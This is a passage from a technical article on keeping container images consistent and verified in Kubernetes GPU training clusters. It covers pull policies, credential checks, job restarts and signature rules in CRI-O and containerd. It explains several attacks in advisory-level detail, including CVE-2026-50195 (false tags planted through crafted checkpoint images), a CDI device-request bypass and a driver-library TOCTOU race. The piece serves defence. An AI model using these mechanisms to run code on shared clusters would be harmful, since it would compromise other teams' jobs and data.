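| Tag v1.2 | Never | The node's table | A |
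| Digest of A | Always | Registry or mirror | A, or nothing if the pull fails |
| Digest of A | IfNotPresent | The node's store | A |
| Digest of A | Never | The node's store | A |

If a node has no copy, it pulls the tag and gets B under IfNotPresent, but the container fails to start under Never. If four new nodes join a cluster of four old ones, a job file that uses IfNotPresent can run A on the old nodes and B on the new ones.

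One user's pull policy can also change which image another user's pod runs. When a pod with the Always policy pulls v1.2, the runtime updates the node's entry for that tag to B, and the next pod on that node that requests v1.2 with IfNotPresent also starts B.

If a name has both a tag and a digest, the digest rows apply. CRI-O, for example, removes the tag from such a name, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

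Under the `Always` pull policy, the node checks which image the name refers to each time it starts a container, but the runtime downloads only the layers it lacks. A damaged or altered file on the node's disk can therefore remain there no matter how many times the image is pulled.

### Forcing every pod to ask the registry

The AlwaysPullImages admission controller sets the image pull policy to Always on every pod it processes, even if the job file sets a different one. This keeps nodes from using stale tags, as long as any mirror they use is up to date.

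The drawback is that the registry has to be available for every rollout, every increase in the number of pods and every restart, as Kubernetes' *Image Pull Policy the way you always thought it worked!* explains. The network traffic is small, but during a registry outage, a training worker may be unable to start even on a node that already has the whole 20-gigabyte image on its disk.

Forcing the policy also keeps private images private, but newer versions of Kubernetes can do this without contacting the registry each time.

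### The credential check

For more than ten years, IfNotPresent let any pod start a private image that another user's pod had already pulled to the node. Kubernetes 1.33 added a check against this as an alpha feature, and in version 1.35 the check is in beta and on by default.

The kubelet keeps records of its pulls on the node's disk. For a private image, the check works like this:

1. Before the first pull, the kubelet records that it intends to pull the image.
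2. It pulls the image with the pod's credentials, which usually come from a Kubernetes Secret, an object that stores sensitive data.
3. If the pull succeeds, it records a hash of the credentials and the Secret they came from, and deletes the first record.
4. When another pod asks for the image, the kubelet compares that pod's credentials with the records. If the hash or the Secret matches, the pod may use the stored copy, and the kubelet doesn't contact the registry.
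5. If neither matches, the kubelet tries to pull the image with the new credentials, and the registry decides.

Under Never, the kubelet can't take the last step, so it refuses a pod whose credentials don't match.

An administrator chooses between four settings:

| Setting | Which stored images the kubelet checks credentials for |
|---|---|
| NeverVerify | None |
| NeverVerifyPreloadedImages (default) | All except those that something other than the kubelet put on the node |
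| NeverVerifyAllowListedImages | All except preloaded images on the administrator's list |
| AlwaysVerify | All |

In an existing cluster, the default can exempt private images that the kubelet pulled itself from the check. When an administrator first turns the check on, or upgrades to a version that does, the kubelet has no records of earlier pulls, so it treats every image on the disk as preloaded. Deleting the directory of records has the same effect the next time the kubelet restarts. Kubernetes advises administrators who are concerned about this to remove those private images from the nodes before turning the check on.

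Revoking a password at the registry doesn't end access to copies on a node either, because credentials that worked once still match the record. Kubernetes' 2025 article and its current documentation also differ on what happens when a team replaces its credentials. The article says pods can keep using the stored copy if the new credentials are in the same Secret, while the documentation says new credentials require a new pull. A team that depends on either behavior should test it on its own version of Kubernetes.

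The check only verifies that a pod is allowed to use an image, so in the example above, a pod with matching credentials passes and runs A, the outdated image. The check doesn't hash the image's files either.

The check can cause two pods on one node to run different images. Suppose two teams are both allowed to pull v1.2, and the node has a copy, A, fetched with the first team's credentials. The first team starts another pod and gets A from the disk. A minute later, the second team starts a pod with the same image name and pull policy. Its credentials don't match the record, so the kubelet pulls v1.2 from the registry and should get a different image, B.

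### CVE-2026-50195: a false tag on the node

Some container runtimes can save a running container, including its memory, and restore it later. The saved state is called a checkpoint, and is unrelated to the checkpoints of model weights that training jobs write. A user can pack a container checkpoint into an image, and the image's configuration then records which image the original container was running.

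On 18 June, Karp (2026) announced in *Patch releases addressing CVE-2026-50195* that containerd had trusted this record without validating it. Anyone with permission to create pods could use a crafted checkpoint image to make containerd pull a malicious image and store it under a tag they chose. If another pod then started on the same node with that tag and a pull policy of IfNotPresent or Never, it ran the malicious image. The attacker's code had that pod's identity, and so presumably its access to data and secrets.

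In the notation used so far, for a victim's image name *n*:

R(*n*, *t*, registry) = the genuine image

R(*n*, *t*, node) = the attacker's image

Making the tag immutable would not have helped, because the tag in the registry never moved. An admission controller that verified the signature but left the tag in the pod spec would have checked the genuine image, and the node would still have started the malicious one. At its default setting, the credential check would probably have let the pod through, because containerd had pulled the malicious image without the kubelet, which would have treated the image as preloaded.

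Pods with the Always policy were not exposed because they don't rely on the node's table. Pods that specified their image by digest were probably safe too, although the advisory covers only tags.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-50195* (2026) lists three affected series of containerd:

| Series | Affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1.0 to 2.1.8 | 2.1.9 |
| 2.2 | 2.2.0 to 2.2.4 | 2.2.5 |
| 2.3 | 2.3.0 and 2.3.1 | 2.3.2 |

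Some descriptions of the flaw say it affects "versions prior to" the fixed ones, which would include the older 1.7 and 2.0 series. MITRE's ranges are more likely to be right, because the same announcement lists fixed releases in the 1.7 and 2.0 series for two other flaws but not for this one.

The release notes for containerd 2.3.2 list the fix as "cri: do not re-tag restored checkpoints". It prevents new false tags but probably doesn't remove any already on a node's disk, so it would be prudent to delete the stored images or replace the node after updating.

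According to the advisory copied in Docker's *CVE-2026-50195*, the only workaround for clusters that can't update is to allow only trusted images. An admission policy can enforce this for the image named in the pod, which in this attack is the checkpoint image. It can't do so for the second image, which is named only in the checkpoint's configuration, so it has to block the checkpoint image.

According to containerd's threat model, this kind of attack requires a cluster that uses checkpoint and restore, but it can affect the host before CRIU, the program that restores the saved process, has started. A node might therefore still have the false tag even if the restore fails.

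#### Ratings and discovery

The severity ratings vary widely. Karp's announcement calls the flaw critical. SUSE lists its own score next to those of the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-50195* (2026) gives a rating without a score, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50195* (2026) adds another score without naming its source.

| Rated by | Score out of 10 | Level |
|---|---|---|
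| containerd's announcement | None | Critical |
| National Vulnerability Database | 9.9 | Critical |
| SUSE | 8.8 | Important |
| Origin not named by OpenCVE | 6.7 | Moderate |
| GitHub | 5.6 | Medium |
| Red Hat | None | Medium |

The scores differ mainly in their assumptions about the attacker and the damage. The 9.9 is based on an attacker who works over a network with few privileges and does serious harm beyond containerd. SUSE made the same assumptions, except that the attacker needs local access. The 6.7 is based on an attacker who already has high privileges. GitHub used a newer version of the scoring system, which rates damage to containerd separately from damage to other systems. GitHub rated only the damage to other systems as high.

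The higher scores are more realistic for a shared GPU cluster, because ordinary users can create pods there and other teams' jobs run on the same nodes. On a single-team cluster, an attacker who can create pods could often run malicious code more directly.

As of 1 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw, and OpenCVE puts the estimated probability of exploitation below 1%.

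Four parties found the flaw independently: Henry Beberman of Microsoft, the Google Kubernetes Engine security team using Google's AI model Gemini, Anthropic's researchers working with the company's model Claude, and Robert Prast. Because they found it at around the same time, an attacker with similar tools probably could have too, which is a good reason to update quickly. Three of the five flaws that containerd fixed that day were in the code that restores checkpoints.

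### When the node checks hashes

A pull by digest lets the runtime detect any change to the downloaded bytes, but a node may start containers from those bytes for months. Karp (2024), in *containerd internals images*, explains that containerd first saves the compressed layers in one area of the disk, the content store. It then unpacks them into another area as snapshots, which are directories or volumes that hold a container's files. The hash checks take place during these two steps:

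| Step | What containerd compares | When it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a download | The object's bytes with its digest | The object is already stored |
| Unpacking a layer | The uncompressed layer with the hash in the configuration | A matching snapshot already exists |
| Reading a stored object again | Nothing, by default | |
| Starting a container | Nothing, as far as its documentation shows | |

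To decide whether a matching snapshot exists, containerd uses a chain ID, a hash that covers a layer and everything below it. If *u*(*i*) is the hash of uncompressed layer *i*, the image specification defines the chain ID as

*k*(1) = *u*(1)

*k*(*i*) = H(*k*(*i* − 1), *u*(*i*))

where H hashes the two values as text with a space between them. The same layer on top of different layers therefore has a different chain ID, and two images share a snapshot only if all their layers match up to that point.

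containerd's source code shows what happens when the node already has a snapshot with the right chain ID. The unpacking function moves on to the next layer without unpacking or hashing anything. This saves a lot of time with GPU images, which often share many gigabytes of base layers. It also means that the result of a single check, made when the node first unpacked the layer, applies to every later image that uses it.

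The containerd Book's *Images, Content, And Snapshots* describes how containerd, after a successful check, labels the stored layer with the hash of its uncompressed contents. The label records that earlier result and wouldn't change if someone altered the unpacked files afterwards.

An early containerd design document, *data flow*, lists the steps for starting a container. The runtime looks up the image's digest by name, finds the manifest and the snapshots, creates a writable layer on top and runs the container. containerd's *Content Flow* describes the same order. Neither lists a step that rehashes the files.

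The threat model confirms this for the content store, where an ordinary read returns whatever is on the disk. Some systems can check reads with fs-verity, a Linux kernel feature, but it protects the stored downloads and not the unpacked files that a container uses. The containerd project doesn't count this as a vulnerability, because changing either set of files requires root access to the node.

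There is less evidence for CRI-O, which uses the same image libraries as Podman, a tool for running containers without Kubernetes. In a Podman fault report at Red Hat, Podman failed with the error "does not match config's DiffID" while writing a layer to local storage, so the libraries do check a layer's hash when they store it. The check stopped an import that had worked in an earlier version, so the cause may have been a bug rather than a bad file. No published source seems to describe another check when CRI-O starts a container.

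#### Local names that contain a digest

When a pod names an image by digest and the node already has a copy, the runtime may compare that digest with the stored image, or it may only look for an entry with the right name. In the second case, if an entry contained the digest of image A but pointed to image B, the runtime would start B.

Public documentation doesn't settle which image containerd or CRI-O takes from the node's disk. *package image*, which documents an older version of containerd's image store for Kubernetes, says only that one function converts an image reference to an image ID. For CRI-O, Debian's *storage_reference.go* shows part of the shared library. If a digest refers to an index, the code picks the manifest for the node's processor and checks whether the stored image is based on it. This check compares records on the disk, and the code doesn't show that the library hashes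 the manifest or the files again.

Whether a runtime checks a stored image against the digest in its name matters only if someone can create a false entry. That normally takes root access, but CVE-2026-50195 let ordinary users do it for tags. An administrator can test a runtime on a spare node by storing a harmless image under a name that contains another image's digest, then starting a pod with that name under the Never pull policy. If the pod starts, the runtime did not check the image against the digest.

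### Preloaded disks

Large images take a long time to download, so some cluster operators put them on a node's disk in advance, often by building them into the disk image that new nodes start from. Pods can then use them under the IfNotPresent or Never pull policy.

Preloading a container image onto a node's disk moves the tag lookup to the day someone built the disk image. If an administrator pulls v1.2 in March and uses the disk image until June, every new node starts with the copy from March. Nodes that started from older disk images can have a different copy under the same tag. According to the Kubernetes documentation, preloading is unreliable where a cloud provider replaces nodes automatically, because the replacements may not have the images.

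A preloaded tag may never have come from a registry. containerd can load an image from a file, and whoever loads it can choose its name. The credential check doesn't catch a misnamed image, because by default it exempts preloaded images. A team that preloads images should record their digests when it builds the disk and use those digests in its job files. If the disk then has the wrong image, IfNotPresent pulls the right one, unless the runtime accepts a false local name.

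Without preloading, large images can add to the delay between the admission check and the tag lookup on the node. By default, the kubelet pulls one image at a time. If a pod needs v1.2 while the node is still downloading another team's 20-gigabyte image, the pull for v1.2 has to wait, and the tag can move in the meantime. An administrator can allow parallel pulls, but the kubelet still pulls a single pod's images one after another.

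### Lazy loading

With lazy loading, a container starts before its image has fully downloaded, and the node fetches each part of a layer when a program first reads it. A training job may use only a small part of a large image in its first minutes, so this can cut start-up time considerably.

Lazy loading doesn't fit the usual hash checks, because a node can't compute a layer's hash until it has the whole layer. In containerd, an add-on called a remote snapshotter handles lazy loading by reporting that a snapshot for the layer already exists. containerd then skips the layer, as it does with any layer it has already unpacked, so the snapshotter has to verify the data itself.

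One solution is to hash each part of the layer separately. In eStargz, a layer format designed for lazy loading, every layer has a table of contents T that lists the hashes of its chunks. The manifest M contains the hash of that table:

*m* = H(M), where M contains H(T)

H(T) covers T, where T contains H(chunk 1), H(chunk 2) and so on

The snapshotter checks the table first and then each chunk as it arrives, so the image's digest still covers every byte that the container reads. If a format keeps its list of hashes in a separate object that the manifest doesn't mention, the digest doesn't protect that list.

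containerd's threat model treats all add-ons as fully trusted, so containerd offers no protection if a snapshotter checks the chunks badly or not at all. An administrator should find out whether the chosen snapshotter verifies each chunk, and whether a setting can turn this off. The node also depends on the registry or mirror for longer, because a program may read a new part of the image hours after it started.

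containerd can also mount layers in a format called EROFS without unpacking them. It doesn't inspect the structure of such a layer before the Linux kernel reads it, so a malicious layer could exploit a flaw in the kernel. This applies only if an administrator has configured containerd for the format.

### Driver files that are not in the image

A GPU container needs NVIDIA's driver libraries, which must work with the driver installed on the node, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the node's libraries and GPU devices to the container when it starts. The image's digest doesn't cover these files. Eight workers can run the same image and still use different driver versions if an administrator has updated only some of the nodes.

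The toolkit has also had a time-of-check gap of its own, CVE-2025-23359. It checked a compatibility library and then mounted it by its path, which the kernel looked up a second time. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) describes how an attacker could swap the library between the check and the mount, which could expose the host's files inside the container. Naeem and Henry reproduced the race with a tool that pauses the program just before the mount. Their attacker was an unprivileged user with write access to the library's directory, which another container sharing that directory might also have. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to and including 1.17.3, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.4.

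A checkpoint image could also add devices. CVE-2026-53492, which Prast reported to containerd, concerns the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe GPUs and other devices to a container runtime. When containerd restored a container, it kept the device requests stored in the checkpoint, even if the pod had not asked for those devices. A user who could create pods could therefore bypass Kubernetes' GPU allocation or gain access to parts of the host's file system. This worked only if the node had CDI turned on and had a description of the requested device, which is likely on many GPU nodes. The fixed versions are the same as for CVE-2026-50195, but a container restored before the update may keep the extra devices until someone recreates it.

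## Queued jobs, restarts and replacement workers

A web server usually starts within minutes of deployment, but a training job may wait days for free GPUs, then run for weeks and restart many times. The original check goes out of date during the long wait, and each restart can make the nodes look up the tag again.

### While the job waits

Kueue, an open-source queueing system for Kubernetes, holds jobs back until the cluster has room for them. It uses the word "admission" in its own sense. The API server's admission controllers decide whether Kubernetes accepts an object, while admission in Kueue's *Concepts* means allowing a job to start creating pods. A job with eight workers might go through both like this:

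1. Monday, 09:00: The team submits the Job. The API server runs its admission controllers on the Job object, including the pod template inside it.
2. Kueue creates a matching object called a Workload and keeps the Job suspended. A suspended Job has no pods, according to Kueue's *Troubleshooting Jobs*.
3. Wednesday, 14:00: Enough GPUs are free. Kueue reserves them, waits for any extra checks the administrator has set up, and admits the Workload.
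4. The Job controller creates eight pods, and the API server runs its admission controllers on each of them.
5. 14:05: The nodes resolve the tag and start the containers.

By the time the nodes resolve the tag, a check on the Job is 53 hours old and a check on the pods is five minutes old. The wait can also start over. Kueue's *Admission* describes how Kueue releases the reserved resources and puts the job back in the queue if a cloud provider runs short of machines.

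Some teams submit pods without a Job. Kueue can queue these too, but the pods already exist while they wait, so their admission check also happens on Monday. If the controller leaves the tag in place, the gap is again 53 hours. Kubernetes' built-in group scheduling feature, described in *PodGroup Scheduling*, also works on existing pods. It is in beta in version 1.37 and off by default.

In a multi-cluster setup, a pod submitted to one cluster stays on hold there while a counterpart runs in another, as Kueue's *Run Plain Pod in Multi-Cluster* shows. The image policy must therefore also apply in the second cluster.

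Kueue can also stop a running job to make room for a more important one. It suspends the Job, and Kubernetes deletes the pods. When Kueue resumes the Job, the Job controller creates new pods, which go through admission again. If pods were submitted without a Job, whoever created them has to create the replacements, according to Kueue's *Run Plain Pods*.

### What each later event checks again

Admission controllers run when a request to the API server creates or changes an object. The kubelet can restart a container without such a request. The table applies to pods that still name their image by tag.

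| Event | Does admission run again? | Does the node look up the tag again? |
|---|---|---|
| A container crashes and restarts in place | No | Yes, at the registry under Always or in its own table under IfNotPresent |
| All of a pod's containers restart in place | No | Yes, as above, for every container |
| The kubelet program restarts | No | No, the containers keep running |
| A node reboots and keeps its pods | No | Yes, according to the pull policy |
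| Someone changes a running pod's CPU or memory | Only in controllers set to handle such updates | Only if the change restarts the container |
| A job gets more workers | Yes, for the new pods | Yes, for the new pods |
| A new pod replaces a failed one | Yes, for the new pod | Yes, at the registry if its node has no copy |
| An administrator rebuilds a node with an empty disk | Yes, for the replacement pods | Yes, at the registry even under IfNotPresent |
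| Kueue stops a job and later readmits it | Yes, for every pod | Yes, according to the pull policy |

Replacing a pod triggers admission because the replacement is a new pod. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, Kubernetes never moves a pod to another node. A controller instead creates a nearly identical pod, which may have the same name but gets a new unique ID.

Kubernetes developers are discussing a way to add containers to a running pod, which may become another event on the list. In the mailing-list thread *Re: KEP-5972* (2026), one developer doubts that Kubernetes can force outside admission controllers that run when a pod is created to also run when it is updated.

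### In-place restarts under the Always policy

Suppose a controller verifies the signature on v1.2 on Wednesday but leaves the tag in the pod. The tag points to image A. Someone moves it to an unsigned image B on Thursday, and one worker's process crashes at 03:00 on Friday. The kubelet starts a new container in the same pod. Because the policy is Always, the runtime asks the registry for the tag's digest:

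R(*n*, Wednesday, registry) = A

R(*n*, Friday, registry) = B

The worker now runs B without a new admission check, even though the cluster requires signatures. Under IfNotPresent, the node would have restarted A from its disk. The Always policy prevents a job from running an old copy stored on the node, but here it pulls the unchecked image. Clusters are most exposed when they force Always on every pod and verify images without writing the digest into the pod.

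In-place restarts are becoming more common because they save time on large training jobs. Kubernetes 1.35 introduced the RestartAllContainers rule, and Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026) reports that it has been on by default since version 1.36. A small helper container watches the training process and exits with an agreed code when something goes wrong. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5532* (2025), the kubelet then kills and removes the pod's containers, keeps the pod's network address and GPUs, and repeats the normal start-up sequence.

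JobSet can use this rule to restart a whole training job. *In place restart* (Tinti Tomio and Reddy) reports that a prototype tested on 5,000 nodes cut the restart time from 2 minutes 10 seconds to 10 seconds. The restart is faster because it does not recreate the pods, so healthy workers also skip the admission check they would go through in a full restart.

DaoCloud's *Kubernetes x JobSet* says that in-place restarts involve no image pulls because the nodes already have the image. But its sample job uses `pytorch/pytorch:latest` without setting a pull policy, so Kubernetes defaults to `Always`. Each restart would therefore contact the registry and could bring in a new version of PyTorch.

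### How workers end up on different code

Most large training jobs are synchronous, so losing one worker stops the others. JobSet then restarts all the workers from the last saved copy of the model. According to JobSet, its default Recreate strategy deletes and recreates every pod. The in-place strategy replaces only the failed pod and restarts the healthy ones where they are.

Suppose the eight workers start on image A, the publisher moves the tag to B a week later, and then one node fails. The replacement node has no copy of the image, and the tag doesn't move again during the restart.

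| Image name in the job | JobSet recreates all pods | JobSet replaces one pod and restarts seven in place |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of A in the JobSet's template | All run A | All run A |
| Tag, with a controller that adds a digest to each new pod | All run B | Seven run A, one runs B |
| Tag, with Always | All run B | All run B |
| Tag, with IfNotPresent | A on nodes with a copy, B on others | Seven run A, one runs B |

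If the digest is added when each pod is created, a job can end up running two different images after JobSet restarts it in place. When one pod in an eight-pod job is replaced, the other seven keep the digest they received at the start, while the replacement gets the tag's current digest.

A digest in the job template prevents this, even for replacements made weeks later, as long as the restart keeps the template. A full JobSet restart recreates the Jobs, so a controller that writes digests into Jobs looks up the tag again for each one. The digest is safest in the JobSet or in Kubeflow's TrainingRuntime. Workers on different processor types can still get different images from an index.

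Even a single worker can briefly run two images, because by default a Job creates the replacement pod as soon as the old one begins to shut down (Kubernetes, 2023). JobSet's in-place design avoids this overlap by requiring the old pod to fail fully first.

#### What a mixed job does to the model

In the simplest form of distributed training, every worker has a full copy of the model's weights *w*. Worker *i* computes a gradient *g*(*i*), the direction in which its share of the data would change the weights. The workers average their gradients and apply the same update:

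*g* = (*g*(1) + … + *g*(8)) / 8

*w*(new) = *w* − η*g*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If image B prepares the training data differently, one of the eight gradients is wrong, and every worker applies an average that includes an eighth of the error. The eight copies of the model stay identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

If B instead changes the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2, seven workers compute *w* − 0.1*g* and one computes *w* − 0.2*g*. Their copies of *w* differ by 0.1*g* after one step and will probably drift further apart. In both cases, training can continue without an error message. Incompatible library versions may well cause a crash, which would be easier to deal with.

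Library versions can also change how a job fails. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model with NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a bug in NCCL 2.27 made the job hang when a network card failed, while version 2.28 reported an error. Failures in a job that mixed the two versions could be hard to diagnose.

Finding one bad worker among thousands can take days. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe 37 interruptions at Meta caused by numerical errors and silently corrupted data. They traced the interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. Mixed images didn't cause those faults, but a worker running slightly different code could produce similar symptoms.

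The training method in that paper could also keep a job running on mixed images for longer. It divides the job into groups of thousands of GPUs and restarts only the group with the failed machine, while the others keep training. If the restarted group picks up a new image, no job-wide restart follows to put all the groups back on the same image.

Reflection reduced the risk by treating each training launch as a software release. It froze the code, built one Docker image in advance and used it for every relaunch. This keeps the workers on the same code as long as nobody moves the image's tag.

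### The chance of restarting at the wrong moment

A brief tag hijack affects a running job only if a node looks up the tag during it. If failures occur independently, at an average of one every *T* minutes, the chance of at least one during a window of *w* minutes is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*w*/*T*)

The newest published failure rate for a large run is from Beam, whose pretraining on 6,144 GPUs needed 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of running time, or one every 4.7 hours. *MoFa* (2025) reports that an older run, Meta's Llama 3, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

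The table uses 28 minutes, the length of the KICS exposure, and 83 minutes, the longer figure in some accounts of it.

| Training run | Average time between failures | Chance in 28 minutes | Chance in 83 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 4.7 hours | 9% | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 3 hours | 14% | 37% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 79% | 99% |

The 28-minute figure for Llama 3, for example, is 1 − exp(−28/180), or about 14%. These probabilities apply once someone has hijacked the tag the job uses, so the risk for an average training run is much lower. They also assume that the job is running throughout the window, no cache is serving an older image and every failure leads to a new registry lookup.

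The last assumption fits a job that uses a tag with the Always pull policy. In Beam's case, every trainer failure restarted the whole job, so under Always a single badly timed restart could have put the wrong image on all the training nodes. Under IfNotPresent, the only restarts that count are replacements on nodes without a copy of the image, because only those pull it.

*Leto* (2026) cites one study in which a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures, across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another in which it was enough for 73%, on 256 GPUs. If every other failure put a worker on a node without a copy of the image, Beam's 9% would fall to about 7% using the first figure or 3% using the second.

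Failures may not be independent either. *PHOENIX* (2026) notes that they can come in bursts, and several power failures took down Beam's entire cluster. At the same average rate, bursts make a given window less likely to contain any failure, but a window that does contain one may contain several. Still, Beam's figures fit the simple formula fairly well. The formula predicts another failure within an hour after about 20 of the 103 recoveries. In the report, there were 19 crashes before the job had returned to full speed, which typically took about an hour.

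A worker that picks up the malicious image keeps running it after the publisher restores the tag, until the worker restarts or is replaced. At Beam's failure rate, it would run the image for another 4.7 hours on average.

### When the approval is withdrawn

Pinning the digest in the template creates the opposite problem, because the job keeps asking for the same image even if it would no longer pass the check. Suppose a publisher's signing key leaks in the third week of a run, and the administrator removes the key from the cluster's policy. The eight running pods continue as before. What happens next depends on how the job is interrupted:

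- If a process crashes, the kubelet restarts it in place. The image runs on without a new check, perhaps until the job ends.
- If a node fails, the replacement pod has to pass admission. The controller refuses it, and the other seven workers can't continue.
- If Kueue stops the job to make room for another, the controller refuses all eight pods when the job's turn comes again.

Chainguard warns that nobody can predict when such a refusal will come. A refusal that leaves a 10,000-node job idle for an hour would waste $168,000, at the rate of $16.80 per node per hour that Tinti Tomio and Reddy assume.

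Removing the image from the registry can stop even an in-place restart, which withdrawing a key can't do, but only if the image pull policy is `Always` and no mirror still has a copy.

The right response depends on why the approval ended. For a routine key change, the administrator can accept the old key until current jobs finish, or the publisher can sign the same digest with the new key. If the image is malicious, the administrator should stop the job immediately instead of waiting for a restart to trigger a check. In either case, the administrator needs to know which running jobs no longer meet the policy. Chainguard recommends checking running workloads continuously and testing each policy change against them before enforcing it.

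## Checking the image on the node

An admission controller can't recheck an image when a container restarts in place, and it doesn't inspect the copy that a node already has on disk or pulls from a mirror. An administrator can cover these cases by moving the check to the node, into the software that pulls the image or creates the container.

Kubernetes' *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* argues for checking the image on the node. The machine that runs the admission check is usually not the one that pulls the image, and if an attacker takes over the admission controller, the cluster loses its only check.

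A check on the node also removes the second lookup. If the runtime resolves the tag once, checks the digest it gets and pulls that same digest, moving the tag in between has no effect. When the worker crashed at 03:00 on Friday, someone had already moved its tag to an unsigned image. A runtime that required signatures would have refused the new image, and the worker would have stayed down. That would have stopped the job but prevented unchecked code from running.

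A rule in the runtime also covers static pods, which bypass admission.

### Signature rules in CRI-O

CRI-O reads its rules from a file on the node called policy.json. The sample in the Kubernetes article rejects every image by default and makes an exception for one repository, quay.io/crio/signed. Images there need a Sigstore signature from a particular email address, which the signer must have proved by logging in through GitHub. When a node pulls the tag latest from that repository, CRI-O does the following:

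1. It finds the rules for the repository.
2. It gets the digest behind the tag and looks in the repository for a signature stored under a name that contains the digest.
3. It downloads the signature and compares the signer and the repository recorded in it with the rules.
4. It allows the pull if everything matches.

The article describes two tests in which CRI-O should refuse an image. CRI-O refuses the signed image after the email address in the policy is changed, because the signer no longer matches. It refuses an unsigned image with the message "A signature was required, but no signature exists". Since version 1.28, Kubernetes has shown the status SignatureValidationFailed for a pod whose image is refused in this way, and the kubelet keeps retrying the pull.

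If CRI-O compares names too loosely, a registry can serve an old image under a newer tag. Suppose the team has signed both v1.2, which has a security flaw, and v1.3, which fixes it. The registry's operator then points v1.3 at the old image. If the rule only requires a signature for the right repository, the node accepts the old image. Under a stricter rule, the node also compares the tag and rejects the image because its signature was made for v1.2. The stricter rule only works if the signer recorded the tag in the signature. Cosign has an option for setting the recorded name.

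A signature rule therefore stops an outsider who has stolen a registry password but not the signing key. It may not stop an attacker who gets into the publisher's release system, as in the first stage of the Trivy attack, because that system may sign whatever it builds. The rule also depends on CRI-O and the policy file, and anyone with root access to the node can edit the file.

#### Images already on the disk

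A check at pull time can miss an image that the node already has. In the Kubernetes article's test, the changed email address had no effect until the test image was deleted from the node.

The gap matters most when namespaces have different rules. CRI-O can read a separate policy for each namespace, using the global policy for any namespace without its own. Suppose namespace A allows any image and namespace B requires signatures. A pod in A pulls an unsigned image, and a pod in B on the same node then starts the stored copy without a check. Red Hat described this in a planning note as a way for a malicious user to get an image pulled "under an unexpected policy".

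The fix was hard because the rules depend on the image name the user had written, but the kubelet passed CRI-O only an image ID or digest when it created a container. CRI-O 1.31 introduced the fix in September 2024. According to Grunert (2024), it validates a namespace's policy when it creates a container as well as when it pulls an image. According to the release notes, this applies only to namespaces that have their own policy (CRI-O, 2024). If a cluster has only a global policy, its operators should therefore remove old images from its nodes after tightening the rules, or start from fresh disks.

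The same release fixed a bug that made signature checking fail for names with both a tag and a digest. Admission controllers write names in this form, so a cluster that uses both kinds of check should run at least this version.

### OpenShift's cluster image policies

Editing policy.json by hand on hundreds of nodes is error-prone. OpenShift, which uses CRI-O, lets an administrator define the rules once as a Kubernetes object, and a component called the Machine Config Operator writes them to every node. The documentation of OKD, the community edition of OpenShift, describes two such objects. A ClusterImagePolicy applies to the whole cluster and an ImagePolicy to one namespace. Each lists the images or repositories it covers and identifies the trusted signer by a public key, a certificate from the organisation's own certificate system or a Sigstore identity.

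If both objects cover the same image, only the cluster's rule applies. A team therefore can't loosen or tighten a rule set by the administrator.

The decision and the treatment of stored images are the same as in plain CRI-O. An ImagePolicy becomes a namespace policy, which CRI-O 1.31 and later versions check again when creating a container. A ClusterImagePolicy goes into the global policy file, and the release notes don't mention a second check for that file.

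Wang (2025), in *Verify Cosign bring-your-own PKI signature on OpenShift*, dates the first preview of these objects to OpenShift 4.16. Both became generally available in version 4.20, according to OKD (2025). OKD's notes also list a default policy as enabled from that version, whereas Red Hat's *Nodes* lists it as newly active by default in OpenShift 4.21. Red Hat's account is the one to use for OpenShift, its own product. The default policy covers only the OpenShift release image, so a team that wants signatures checked on its training images has to write its own policy.

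#### What the default policy broke

Even this narrow rule caused trouble in clusters that use mirrors, because the node looks for the signature in the same place as the image, and many mirrors held the image without its signature. Red Hat's *Impact Admin-ack for Sigstore signature requirements for 4.20-4.21 updates* explains that administrators might not notice at first, because OpenShift turns on the policy near the end of the update to 4.21 and the update itself should go smoothly. Pulls can fail later, for example when Kubernetes reschedules the component that manages cluster updates onto another machine, which then has to pull the release image.

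Red Hat also linked two installation faults to the change, both in clusters without internet access. In one, the pod for the same component failed with SignatureValidationFailed. Red Hat has closed both reports.

Covering more images would add to this work. Red Hat considered extending the rule from the release image to every OpenShift component. Version 4.17 had 189 component images, so a customer with a mirror would have had to copy signatures in the low hundreds instead of just one. The plan depended on a tool that would copy them automatically.

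While the Machine Config Operator applies a rule change to a node, Kubernetes doesn't place new pods there. If a signing key leaks, the administrator has to update the rule on every node, and until that's done, a replacement worker could start on a node that still accepts the leaked key.

### Verifier programs in containerd

containerd doesn't have a built-in rule language like CRI-O's. It can instead run programs that an administrator has put in a particular directory on the node, as containerd's *Image Verification* describes. Before a pull, containerd starts each program and gives it the image name, the digest it has resolved and a short description of the object behind that digest. The program allows the pull by finishing with exit code 0 and blocks it with any other code. Every program that containerd runs has to agree.

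The program can apply any test, such as verifying a signature or checking the image against a list of registries or digests. It receives the digest that containerd is about to pull, so it doesn't need to look up the tag again. A program that did so anyway would repeat the mistake in Kyverno 1.8.3.

Some failures block the pull and others let it through:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A program takes longer than its time limit, 10 seconds in the sample configuration | containerd blocks the pull |
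| A program can't start | containerd blocks the pull |
| The directory is missing or empty | containerd allows the pull |
| There are more programs than the configured maximum, 10 in the sample | containerd runs the first ones by name and skips the rest |

A node whose set-up script failed to install the verifier would pull every image unchecked, and the pod's status would not show it. A verifier that fetches signatures from a slow registry can also exceed the time limit and block good images. If all the nodes of a large job start at once, their requests may slow the registry enough to cause this.

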